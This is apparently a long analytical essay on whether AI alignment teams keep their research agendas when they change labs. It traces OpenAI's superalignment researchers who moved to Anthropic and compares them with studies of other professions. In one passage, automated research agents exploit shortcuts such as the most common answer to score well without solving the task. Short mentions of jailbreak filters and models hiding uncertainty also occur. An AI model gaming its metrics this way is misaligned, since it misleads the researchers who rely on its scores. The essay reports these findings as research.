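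Some members may also continue the work after the leader leaves. In 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, another coauthor of the Transformer paper, with part of his team from the startup Character.AI. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. By then his colleagues had had about two years to teach their methods to others at Google. The Virtue AI group had only a few months, which may not be long enough to finish one substantial research project. A lab that bought Ana, Ben and Chloe's company to learn how they do their review would do well to have its own researchers take part in it from the first week, because at Kim's rates the lab should expect to lose one of the three within a year.

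## OpenAI's superalignment researchers who moved to Anthropic

Press coverage of the groups that Meta and OpenAI hired shows roughly how long they lasted, but very little about their research. The research of OpenAI's superalignment team is better documented, because its members published their methods before the team broke up in May 2024 and some later published on the same problems at Anthropic. Most of the team did not move to Anthropic, so the case mainly shows how an alignment agenda can continue at a new lab without a lift-out.

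### A four-year deadline

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

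Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A system much smarter than its raters might write a million lines of code that none of them could check. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to scale up its work on aligning more powerful systems. The plan depended on the quality of the first automated researcher, and much of the team's other work aimed to make that researcher trustworthy.

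One line of work, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, one model can point out possible mistakes in another model's code, so that a person only has to judge whether each criticism is right. Another line, weak-to-strong generalization, assumes that human supervision will be flawed and studies whether a capable model can learn to do better than its supervisor. The team also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

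Much of this agenda was older than the team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI's previous alignment team, most of which joined the new one, already aimed to train AI systems to assist human evaluation and to do alignment research. Leike lists on his home page a 2018 paper from his time at DeepMind on scalable ways to align AI agents. None of his five co-authors on it worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper five years later, so he had already taken a research problem from one lab to another and continued it with different people.

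### A weak model as the teacher

Superhuman AI did not exist, so nobody could experiment on humans supervising it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for the human. They trained the small model on a task with correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision.

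Their main measure, the performance gap recovered, is the student's improvement over its teacher divided by the largest improvement possible. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the student model would get 90% if trained on correct answers instead, it has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 0.5.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. Encouraging confident predictions during training raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues also warned that the experiment could make the real problem look easier than it is, because a student might imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors.

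### The break-up of May 2024

Leike posted "I resigned" on May 15, 2024, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and his last day was May 16. Sutskever left the same week. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun to integrate the team's work with its other research "weeks ago". If so, the team was already merging into the rest of OpenAI's research before its leaders resigned.

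Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. Nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years, but it received less than either. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products.

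Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. He had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Most of the sources believed the shortage of computing power then got worse, although one thought it dated from the start. The superalignment team seems to have lost its access to top executives while still at OpenAI, so a comparison of its work before and after the move should not assume that it had everything it needed there.

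### Who went to Anthropic, and when

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, as Fortune (2024) reported. The three topics matched his old agenda.

John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over OpenAI's research on the risks of more powerful models after the superalignment team broke up, according to a Wired report summarized by Gizmodo (2024). He left for Anthropic in August. Unlike Leike, he said his decision was not due to a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. By February 2025, he was leaving Anthropic for Mira Murati's startup (Fortune, 2025).

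*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by late August 2024. Both were primary authors on the weak-to-strong paper, and both later worked at Anthropic. A June 2025 paper lists Burns as an Anthropic researcher. He had left by April 2026, when the US Commerce Department chose him to run its AI standards centre and then reversed the decision, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Kirchner's Foresight Institute profile, *Jan Kirchner*, gives Anthropic as his current employer, and he was still publishing on the company's alignment blog in August 2026.

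At least three of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors ended up at Anthropic. Three people make up only 3 of the 66 possible pairs among 12 colleagues, or about 5%. More of the wider team may have joined them, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety there were still at the company in August 2024.

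The researchers moved to Anthropic individually, not as a lift-out. OpenAI had already dissolved the superalignment team by the time Burns, Kirchner and Schulman left. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up. He had left OpenAI in April and was explaining why people resigned, so he may not have known whether some of them later arranged to work together at Anthropic. Even if they did, Anthropic hired only a few members of a larger team, over several months.

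The moves look more like those of US Army civilians who changed teams individually and often rejoined a former colleague. Former colleagues may also attract people from outside the original team. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how chatbots should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026 and reports to Leike, according to The Decoder and Miao's *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (2026).

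Anthropic began with a group that left OpenAI. The Decoder says the founders objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019. They included Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, who had led safety and policy. When they launched Anthropic in 2021, they had no existing staff to win over and could set their own procedures, like the founders of new Dutch accounting firms. But they also had to find the money and computers that an established lab already has. Leike joined a lab that had those things, and he already knew some of the people in charge. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists a 2017 paper he wrote with Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders. Most newcomers lack that advantage, so his case is a poor guide to how a team of strangers would do.

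### The same questions with different co-authors

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) was the first clear continuation in print. The OpenAI paper had proposed that a weak teacher doesn't need to give a strong model new abilities, only to draw out what the model already knows. The Anthropic study removed the teacher. A model labels a set of examples itself, looking for labels that it can best predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, for example, would be a contradiction.

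Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. The method correctly identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human judges. As expected, it failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems would favor them.

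Of the paper's 15 authors, only Burns and Leike had worked on the OpenAI paper. Burns had also published a simpler unsupervised method in 2022, before the superalignment team existed. This suggests that part of the agenda was his own expertise more than the team's, and that he could take it with him.

In April 2026 Anthropic researchers combined two of the old lines of work by asking AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reused the OpenAI paper's basic set-up and measure, and plotted that paper's method as a baseline. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's model Claude then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

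This is substantial progress towards the automated researcher that OpenAI had planned in 2023, at least on problems where a score shows whether an idea works. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without learning anything about weak supervision. When the researchers tested one of the best ideas on a larger Claude model using the company's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Import AI (2026) quotes their explanation that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with.

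Anthropic's researchers had to replace most of the materials. The OpenAI team had used models from the GPT-4 family, chess puzzles and the company's private data on which ChatGPT answers people preferred. The 2026 study used two small, freely available Qwen models and tested them on chat, mathematics and coding. Replacing the materials was easy partly because the experiment works with almost any pair of weak and strong models. A research agenda that depended on one company's largest model or private data would be much harder to restart.

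*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the automated work to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hiding uncertainty, the latter also a subject of Ana, Ben and Chloe's research. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage because they could keep revising their methods, while the human researchers could not. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 plan, but only one of its three authors, Kirchner, had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper.

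The old team supplied two of the 15 authors on the 2025 paper, two of the five on the April 2026 paper and one of the three on the August 2026 paper. Jiaxin Wen, who was not an author of the OpenAI paper, is the only person on all three. Leike has gained other regular co-authors too. Four of his co-authors on the 2025 paper also wrote another paper with him and Schulman that year, about measuring how much training it takes to bring out a model's hidden abilities.

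This looks better for the agenda's future at Anthropic than a newcomer continuing her old work alone. But each of the three papers still has at least one author from the OpenAI team, and much of the 2026 work took place in a fellowship programme. It is unclear whether Anthropic's other researchers would continue the work if Leike and Kirchner left.

Anthropic might have taken up these questions without hiring anyone. Burns and colleagues had published their method and some of their code, and they cited earlier work on scalable oversight by Sam Bowman and others, many of them at Anthropic. Shared authorship makes it likely that the newcomers influenced what Anthropic studied, but doesn't show what it would have studied otherwise.

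### What changed at the new lab

Some of Leike's work at Anthropic seems to come from people who were already there. His home page lists the topics he named when he arrived, plus resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In 2026 he published a paper with 26 co-authors on filters that block such tricks. None of the co-authors had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and one was Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic. The subject was not entirely new to Leike, since OpenAI's plan had included robustness in general, but the group working on it was Anthropic's own.

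Automated interpretability, the use of AI to examine what happens inside a model, was part of OpenAI's plan but is not among the topics on Leike's page. That may only reflect a division of labour, because Anthropic has other researchers who study the inside of models. The work of Anthropic's alignment researchers is also much broader than the superalignment agenda. The company's *Alignment* describes a team that trains Claude, develops its "persona" and investigates cases where Claude has taken unintended actions.

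The four-year deadline did not carry over to Anthropic as a commitment. In September 2026, less than a year before the mid-2027 deadline, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post. An agenda can therefore survive a move and still be far from its goal, but that distance does not show whether the move harmed it.

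### Two glimpses of a routine

Public papers show topics and authorship, not internal routines. Occasionally, though, authors mention how they checked their work.

The results in the 2025 elicitation paper looked too good to be true to the research team. They repeated the experiment on different datasets, copied the data into a new file without the correct labels to make sure none had leaked into training, and had one co-author reproduce the findings with different code. Ana, Ben and Chloe review surprising results in a very similar way. In the OpenAI paper, Burns and colleagues took another precaution. They repeatedly compared their methods with the correct answers during development, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to test the methods on something new.

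Both are sensible ways to avoid fooling oneself, and many scientists do similar things. Neither paper shows whether its authors always worked this way or who suggested it. Of the 15 people who wrote the 2025 paper, 13 had not worked on the OpenAI paper, so the check could easily have been an Anthropic habit or a response to one suspicious result.

The automated studies make some routines much easier to see, because the researchers have to write them into software. In the August 2026 study, an agent must describe its method in a short paper before it sees any results. Another model checks that the code matches the description, and the agents post their results to a shared forum. A lab could copy this procedure without hiring the people who designed it. But people chose the ten problems and decided which tests measured them well enough, and that judgement may be harder to copy.

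### What stayed at OpenAI

Most of the people on the superalignment team when it broke up initially stayed at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that some of them had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Papers from the old team also continued to appear. A study of sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside a model, came out at a conference in 2025. Leo Gao was its first author, and the last three were Leike, Sutskever and Jeff Wu, who had all left OpenAI in 2024. The paper mostly reflects work from before the break-up, so publication dates can mislead about where an agenda is still active.

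OpenAI's later Mission Alignment team had a quite different purpose from the superalignment team, although Miao describes it as a successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gives its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, whereas the superalignment team sought ways to supervise systems smarter than people. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its staff (seven people according to Platformer, six according to Miao) to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left a few months later. The end of his team is evidence that OpenAI often reorganizes this kind of work, but weak evidence that it abandoned the superalignment agenda.

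By September 2026, according to Miao, OpenAI had put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously its head of alignment. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would involve safety earlier and more directly in decisions about models and products. That could give alignment researchers more influence than the superalignment team had when it asked for chips. It could also lead them to spend more time on the next release and less on problems that matter only once AI is smarter than its supervisors.

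## What the studies predict for an alignment team that changes labs

The safety researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 moved one at a time, so their case can't show what an alignment team would keep if it moved together. Predictions about that have to come mostly from studies of other occupations. The main studies differ in who moved, what the researchers could measure, and how they dealt with selection.

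| Setting | Who moved | What researchers measured | Did they observe a routine? | How they handled selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, radio and boat experiments | Single newcomers, pairs or trained groups | Earnings, radios and boats built | Yes, but a very small one | Random assignment in most |
| Wall Street, 1988–1996 | Star analysts, alone or with teammates | Clients' rankings | No | Compared movers with stars who stayed |
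| Dutch accounting, 1880–1986 | Partners and associates | Whether the source disappeared | No | Used departures from an earlier period |
| Silicon Valley law, 1946–1996 | Founders of new firms | Firm failure, women's promotion | Indirectly, through promotions | Controlled for firms' features and history |
| Danish workers | Colleagues who joined a small firm in the same month | Pay | No | Compared the same worker's pay across moves |
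| NBA players | Players, alone or with teammates | Performance, including incumbents' | No | Partly, since players rarely choose their trades |
| American inventors, 1996–2012 | Nobody; a co-inventor died | Patents and earnings | No | Early deaths, with matched living inventors |
| Acquired startups, 1990–2011 | Most of a company's staff | How long they stayed | No | Compared them with similar direct hires |
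| OpenAI to Anthropic, from 2024 | A few researchers, separately | Topics and co-authors | Only glimpses | Not at all |

Researchers observed routines directly only in the laboratory experiments, where people learned them in about an hour. There is therefore much better evidence on whether people who move together do well than on whether they keep working the same way. The study of inventors' deaths controls for selection best, but it isn't about teams that moved.

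### What one person can bring, and what needs a group

A single researcher can bring a research question to a new lab. Jan Leike worked on how to supervise capable AI systems at three successive labs, with largely different co-authors. Inventors who changed companies also kept building on their own earlier patents for years. A lab that only wants to start work on a question therefore rarely needs to hire a whole team.

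Written methods may transfer to another lab even if nobody moves. The CORE-Bench benchmark measures how often AI systems can repeat a published study, using its original code and data, and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale 15 months later. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have published their code, a competing lab could probably have an AI system repeat their study within days. The lab would then have the method as the three wrote it down, but not their reasons for distrusting some of their own results.

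Secrecy rules do more than tacitness to keep unpublished methods at the lab that developed them. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason, which was to keep back confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Information that would help a competitor who read it can't be entirely tacit, and one researcher could remember a good deal of it. Hiring five people instead of one would not get around the secrecy rules, because all five would be bound by them.

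Shared judgement about experiments most clearly requires hiring a group. A host that hires Ana alone gets her ability to spot odd answers but not Ben, who knows what to do when she says that one "reads oddly". People who had learned to build radios together lost their advantage when experimenters gave them new partners, and inventors whose co-inventor died lost mainly the work they would have done together. A note about each partner's strengths might replace some of this, as it did for the radio builders, but it would hardly replace the shared sense of when to stop an experiment.

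The team loses access to the old lab's models and to any code and tools the lab hasn't published. Hiring more of the team doesn't reduce this loss, because every member leaves the same things behind. The size of the loss can vary greatly between research agendas. The weak-to-strong experiments were easy to repeat with free models, but a team that had spent two years mapping how one company's chatbot represents its own uncertainty might have to start over.

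The team also loses its influence over what a lab releases, because that influence depends on managers at the old lab who wait for the team's opinion. A well-known leader may negotiate some influence at the new lab before she arrives, such as a seat at the meeting that approves new versions, but a contract can't guarantee that anyone in that meeting will act on her advice.

So most parts of an agenda either move with one person or don't move at all. The case for a lift-out rests largely on shared judgement, which the studies measured least.

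### Conditional predictions and how far to trust them

Support for a prediction is strong if studies with different weaknesses agree on it. It is moderate if it comes from one good study, or from several with the same weakness, and weak if it comes mainly from interviews, single cases or theory. These grades apply to the settings the studies examined, and every prediction is less certain for an AI lab.

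The best-supported prediction is that a long-established team will lose more than a new one if the host lab splits it up. Inventors whose collaborator died lost more when the two had worked together longer, and the radio experiments, which used random assignment, found that training together helped. This evidence strongly supports the value of familiar partners, but only weakly supports the claim that a long-established team will keep its routine at a new lab. Long experience might also make a team slower to notice that an old habit no longer works.

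A team's output should hold up better at a stronger host than at a weaker one. The evidence for this is moderate. The Wall Street results in *Can They Take It With Them?* clearly support the prediction, but strong banks may have picked analysts who were already improving. Those results don't settle whether moving with colleagues can make up for a weak host, though the groups that left Drexel for County NatWest and BZW suggest that it often can't. For an alignment team, the relevant measure of a host's strength is the resources the team is allowed to use. OpenAI had enormous computing power in 2023, but its superalignment team received much less of it than the company had promised.

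Moderate evidence suggests that routines survive better at a new organization than at an established one. Dutch accounting firms suffered most from group departures when the leavers founded a firm nearby, but this could be because clients followed them. Clients are a less likely explanation for the results of the Silicon Valley promotion study, but that study included few promotions.

If the work is new to the host, the team will probably find it easier to influence the host's direction but harder to perform well. Both predictions have moderate support, the first from research on biotechnology and semiconductor firms and the second from research on Wall Street. Groysberg and Lee concluded in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* that the lower chance of success reinforces firms' tendency to strengthen what they already do. A cautious lab may therefore pass over the team with the most unusual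 agenda, even though that team could teach it the most. Stars hired for new activities kept some of their performance by bringing colleagues, so a lift-out has its clearest advantage over a single hire when the work is new.

Access to leadership probably matters, but the evidence is weak. It comes mainly from team leaders, who had their own reasons to notice it, and from cases such as the superalignment team, which struggled to get computing power after it lost its main ally in leadership. Barret Zoph reported directly to a senior executive when he returned to OpenAI but was leaving within months. Access may be necessary for expensive research but not enough to keep a group in place.

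How incumbents receive the team should matter more for whether a routine spreads than for whether the team itself can keep it. The boat-folding experiments give moderate support for the effect on spread. Research on Wall Street analysts also distinguishes a newcomer's status from their quality. As IESE summarizes it, a firm is likely to benefit only if the star's reputation reflects objectively superior work, because a star with mere status can draw resources away from colleagues without bringing better knowledge. Citations and press coverage would be a poor way for an alignment team to show its quality. The host could ask the team to review 20 experiments, ten of which contain a planted mistake, and have its own staff review the same ones. The incumbents could then judge the newcomers by their results instead of their fame, and might find that their own review works just as well.

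A group also has to stay together to keep its routines. A routine that needs two particular people can't continue after the host puts them on different projects, so this prediction needs little statistical support. It is less clear whether arriving together makes people stay longer. Manroop and colleagues expect it to, especially if the leader comes too. Their reasoning is sensible, but Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz moved with their leader and the group didn't last. Support for their prediction will remain weak until studies compare how long group members and similar people who moved alone stay.

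Experience changing jobs may also help people adjust. Kehoe and Bentley studied 8,700 hedge fund managers at 2,100 American firms between 1992 and 2019, and found that 72% performed worse after joining a new firm. According to Rutgers' *Hopping vs. Hugging*, new hires needed an average of five months to get up to speed, but those who had changed jobs frequently needed only two. By six months the two groups performed similarly. The managers recovered much faster than the star analysts, whose average decline lasted at least five years, so the length of the disruption seems to depend heavily on the job and on how researchers measure success. A lab that judged a team after three months might mistake experience changing jobs for better research.

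### Five people with two possible destinations

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe now have two colleagues. Dev writes the team's software, and Elena tells the chatbot's managers what each finding means for the next release. All five want to leave but keep studying whether chatbots admit ignorance. They can found a small lab or join a large one that already has an alignment group of 20.

The main constraint is the number of training runs. The five repeat every surprising result, and about a third of their experiments produce one. At their own lab, they can do 12 runs a year, enough for nine experiments and three repeats, and nobody can tell them to skip the repeats. The Thursday review continues, and anyone they hire learns it as the normal way to work. Dev has to rebuild the software around free models, which are weaker than the one he used to have. Elena has the least to do, because the new lab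 has no chatbot and so no release to influence. She can publish advice, but nobody has to wait for it before a release.

The large lab can give them 60 runs. If the five team members decide how to use them, they can do 45 experiments and 15 repeats, five times as many of each as before. But the lab requires a manager's approval for each repeat, and the manager approves only five. The team uses the other 55 runs for new experiments. About 18 of these give surprising results, so the team cannot repeat 13 of them. Its members may publish more than they ever did and still sincerely say that they review every surprising result.

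They also have to deal with the 20 incumbents. If that group already studies whether chatbots admit ignorance, it has its own tests and will want to know why the newcomers' tests are better. If it doesn't, the five may find it easier to make the question their own, but fewer people will be able to help them. Elena could have much more influence here than at the small lab, but only once the chatbot's managers trust her, and they may already rely on somebody in the existing group.

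Departures could break up several of the team's working pairs within two years. Five people form ten pairs. Kim found that 12% of ordinary hires left in the first year. If each of the five independently had that chance of leaving every year, the lab could expect about eight pairs to remain after one year and six after two. At the 34% that Kim found for acquired workers, only about four would remain after one year. The lower rate is probably closer for people who chose their host. But colleagues often leave together, so the lab is more likely to keep or lose the whole team than it would be if departures were independent.

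The evidence suggests that the team is more likely to keep its routine at the small lab, but more likely to get results at the large one. Which lab is better for the agenda depends mostly on the research question. The five can learn a lot from free models about how training affects a chatbot's willingness to admit ignorance. But if they suspect that only the most capable models hide uncertainty on purpose, they won't learn much from nine experiments on weak ones, and they should probably take the large lab's offer and bargain hard over who approves the repeats.

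### Published work and private models

Alignment research differs from banking and law in ways that could make these predictions wrong. A star analyst's forecasts reached clients, but her bank had no reason to publish how she made them. Alignment researchers often publish their methods, and sometimes their code. This openness is the best argument that researchers hired individually can bring an alignment agenda with them. Anthropic's 2025 paper on drawing out what a model knows shares only two authors with OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, and those two were evidently enough to continue that line of research. On this view, groups matter less in alignment than the studies of analysts and inventors suggest, because those people depended on colleagues for things that an alignment researcher can now look up.

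The best reply is that papers leave out what a team needs most when its results are ambiguous. If a test finds no sign that a chatbot is hiding uncertainty, the chatbot may be honest or the test may be bad. A paper reports the test that the team finally trusted, but seldom the tests it dropped or what made somebody suspect them. While a semiconductor firm eventually finds out whether its chip works, an alignment team may not learn that its test was wrong before the lab releases the model, so it depends more on colleagues who know when to doubt each other. If that is right, the inventor studies could understate what an alignment team loses when its new lab splits it up.

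Dependence on private models, by contrast, makes a group less valuable than the older studies suggest. Ana learned to spot false modesty by reading thousands of answers from one company's chatbot. Another lab's chatbot may express uncertainty differently, perhaps by giving several answers instead of saying "I'm not sure". If she arrives alone, she will probably ask her new colleagues what is normal. If she arrives with four people who learned from the same chatbot, they may agree with her at once and all be wrong. The card players made a similar mistake when they kept using a familiar sequence of moves on a deal it didn't suit. But they could see that the cards had changed, while Ana's group may not notice that the new chatbot behaves differently.

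The shared skills that Marx and Timmermans describe in *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms* should transfer best if they consist of what teammates know about each other. Knowing that a teammate tests his code twice is as useful at the new lab as at the old one, but knowing the old chatbot's quirks is a firm-specific skill, even if five people share it. The new lab can't easily tell the two kinds of skill apart in an interview, and the team may not be able to either.

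### When know-how moves into AI tools

In every study of other occupations, the skills that mattered belonged to people or to equipment that made no research decisions. That may no longer be true at the leading labs. By June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

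Research output can grow more slowly than code output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could get done. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to AP (2026).

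These changes could move a team's know-how into tools that the source keeps. Suppose Ana marks 5,000 of the chatbot's answers as sincere or falsely modest, and the lab trains a model to reproduce her marks. Ben adds an agent that stops a rerun whenever that model flags an answer as falsely modest, and Chloe has the agent calculate whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Most of the Thursday review now runs without a meeting. If all three leave, the source still has a usable version of the "reads oddly" judgment, and the three have only their memories of how they built it. Nelson and Winter thought that organizations remember by doing. Here the software does much of the team's work, so the source would retain much more know-how than a Dutch accounting firm did after its partners left. A lift-out would then harm the agenda at the source less and bring less of it to the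 host.

This argument is strongest for work that people can turn into repeated judgements with a clear answer, but it could also apply to deciding what to try next in research. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If a lab's own models become good at these decisions, anyone with access to those models may be able to get the judgement that now makes a group worth hiring.

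The best case for people rests on their role in deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Anthropic sells the product, and most users of a coding agent are not alignment researchers, but the pattern is plausible for research too. Ana knows which answers are worth marking, and somebody has to notice that the source's model is still reproducing her old marks after the chatbot has learned a new way to sound modest.

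The same tools also make it easier to start again. Dev might once have needed six months to rebuild the team's software at a new lab. With good coding agents he might need two weeks, provided the new lab has them and he doesn't copy anything he isn't allowed to. Rebuilding code would then hardly delay a team, and a small group or even one person could restart an agenda that used to need ten people. Lift-outs would be less necessary, but the people who choose the experiments would be no less important.

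Over the next year or two, AI tools will most likely reduce the value of colleagues who run experiments sooner than that of colleagues who decide which results to believe. A host that wants an agenda may then do best to hire two or three people who share that judgement and leave most of the implementation to its own AI agents. No one has tested this directly yet, and it would be wrong if most of a team's judgement comes from doing the tedious parts, as Ana's did when she read all those answers.

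When a field moves faster, a team also misses more while it settles in. If an alignment team took five months to settle in, as the average hedge fund manager did, and its field was moving at twice last year's speed, it would miss about as much progress as in ten months at the old pace. The team might need to revise its research questions before running its first experiment at the new lab.

### A successful team with a different agenda

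A team can also do well at its new lab because it gives up its old agenda. The large lab's customers might complain that its chatbot says "I don't know" too often. Ana and her colleagues are the obvious people to fix this, and their methods suit the job. They keep the Thursday review, make the chatbot more confident without making it less accurate, and earn promotions, but nobody is studying whether the chatbot hides what it doesn't know anymore. The move would still be excellent by the standards of the Wall Street or NBA studies.

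Changing the question isn't always a loss. If an experiment shows that the chatbot's false modesty comes from one flaw in its training, the five should fix the flaw and study something else. It matters whether the team stopped because of something it found out or because the host needed its members elsewhere, and a list of its later papers won't always show which.

It would help if, before the move, the five wrote down their main questions, what result would make them drop each one, how much computing time they used and which releases they had delayed, then compared these answers with their answers a year after joining. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate computing power, which would make promises to safety teams somewhat easier to check. But a figure for a whole lab might not show what happened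 to a team of five. If the lab doubled the share of computing power it gave to alignment and used all the added power to make the chatbot sound more confident, the published share would rise even if the team could no longer do training runs for its original question.
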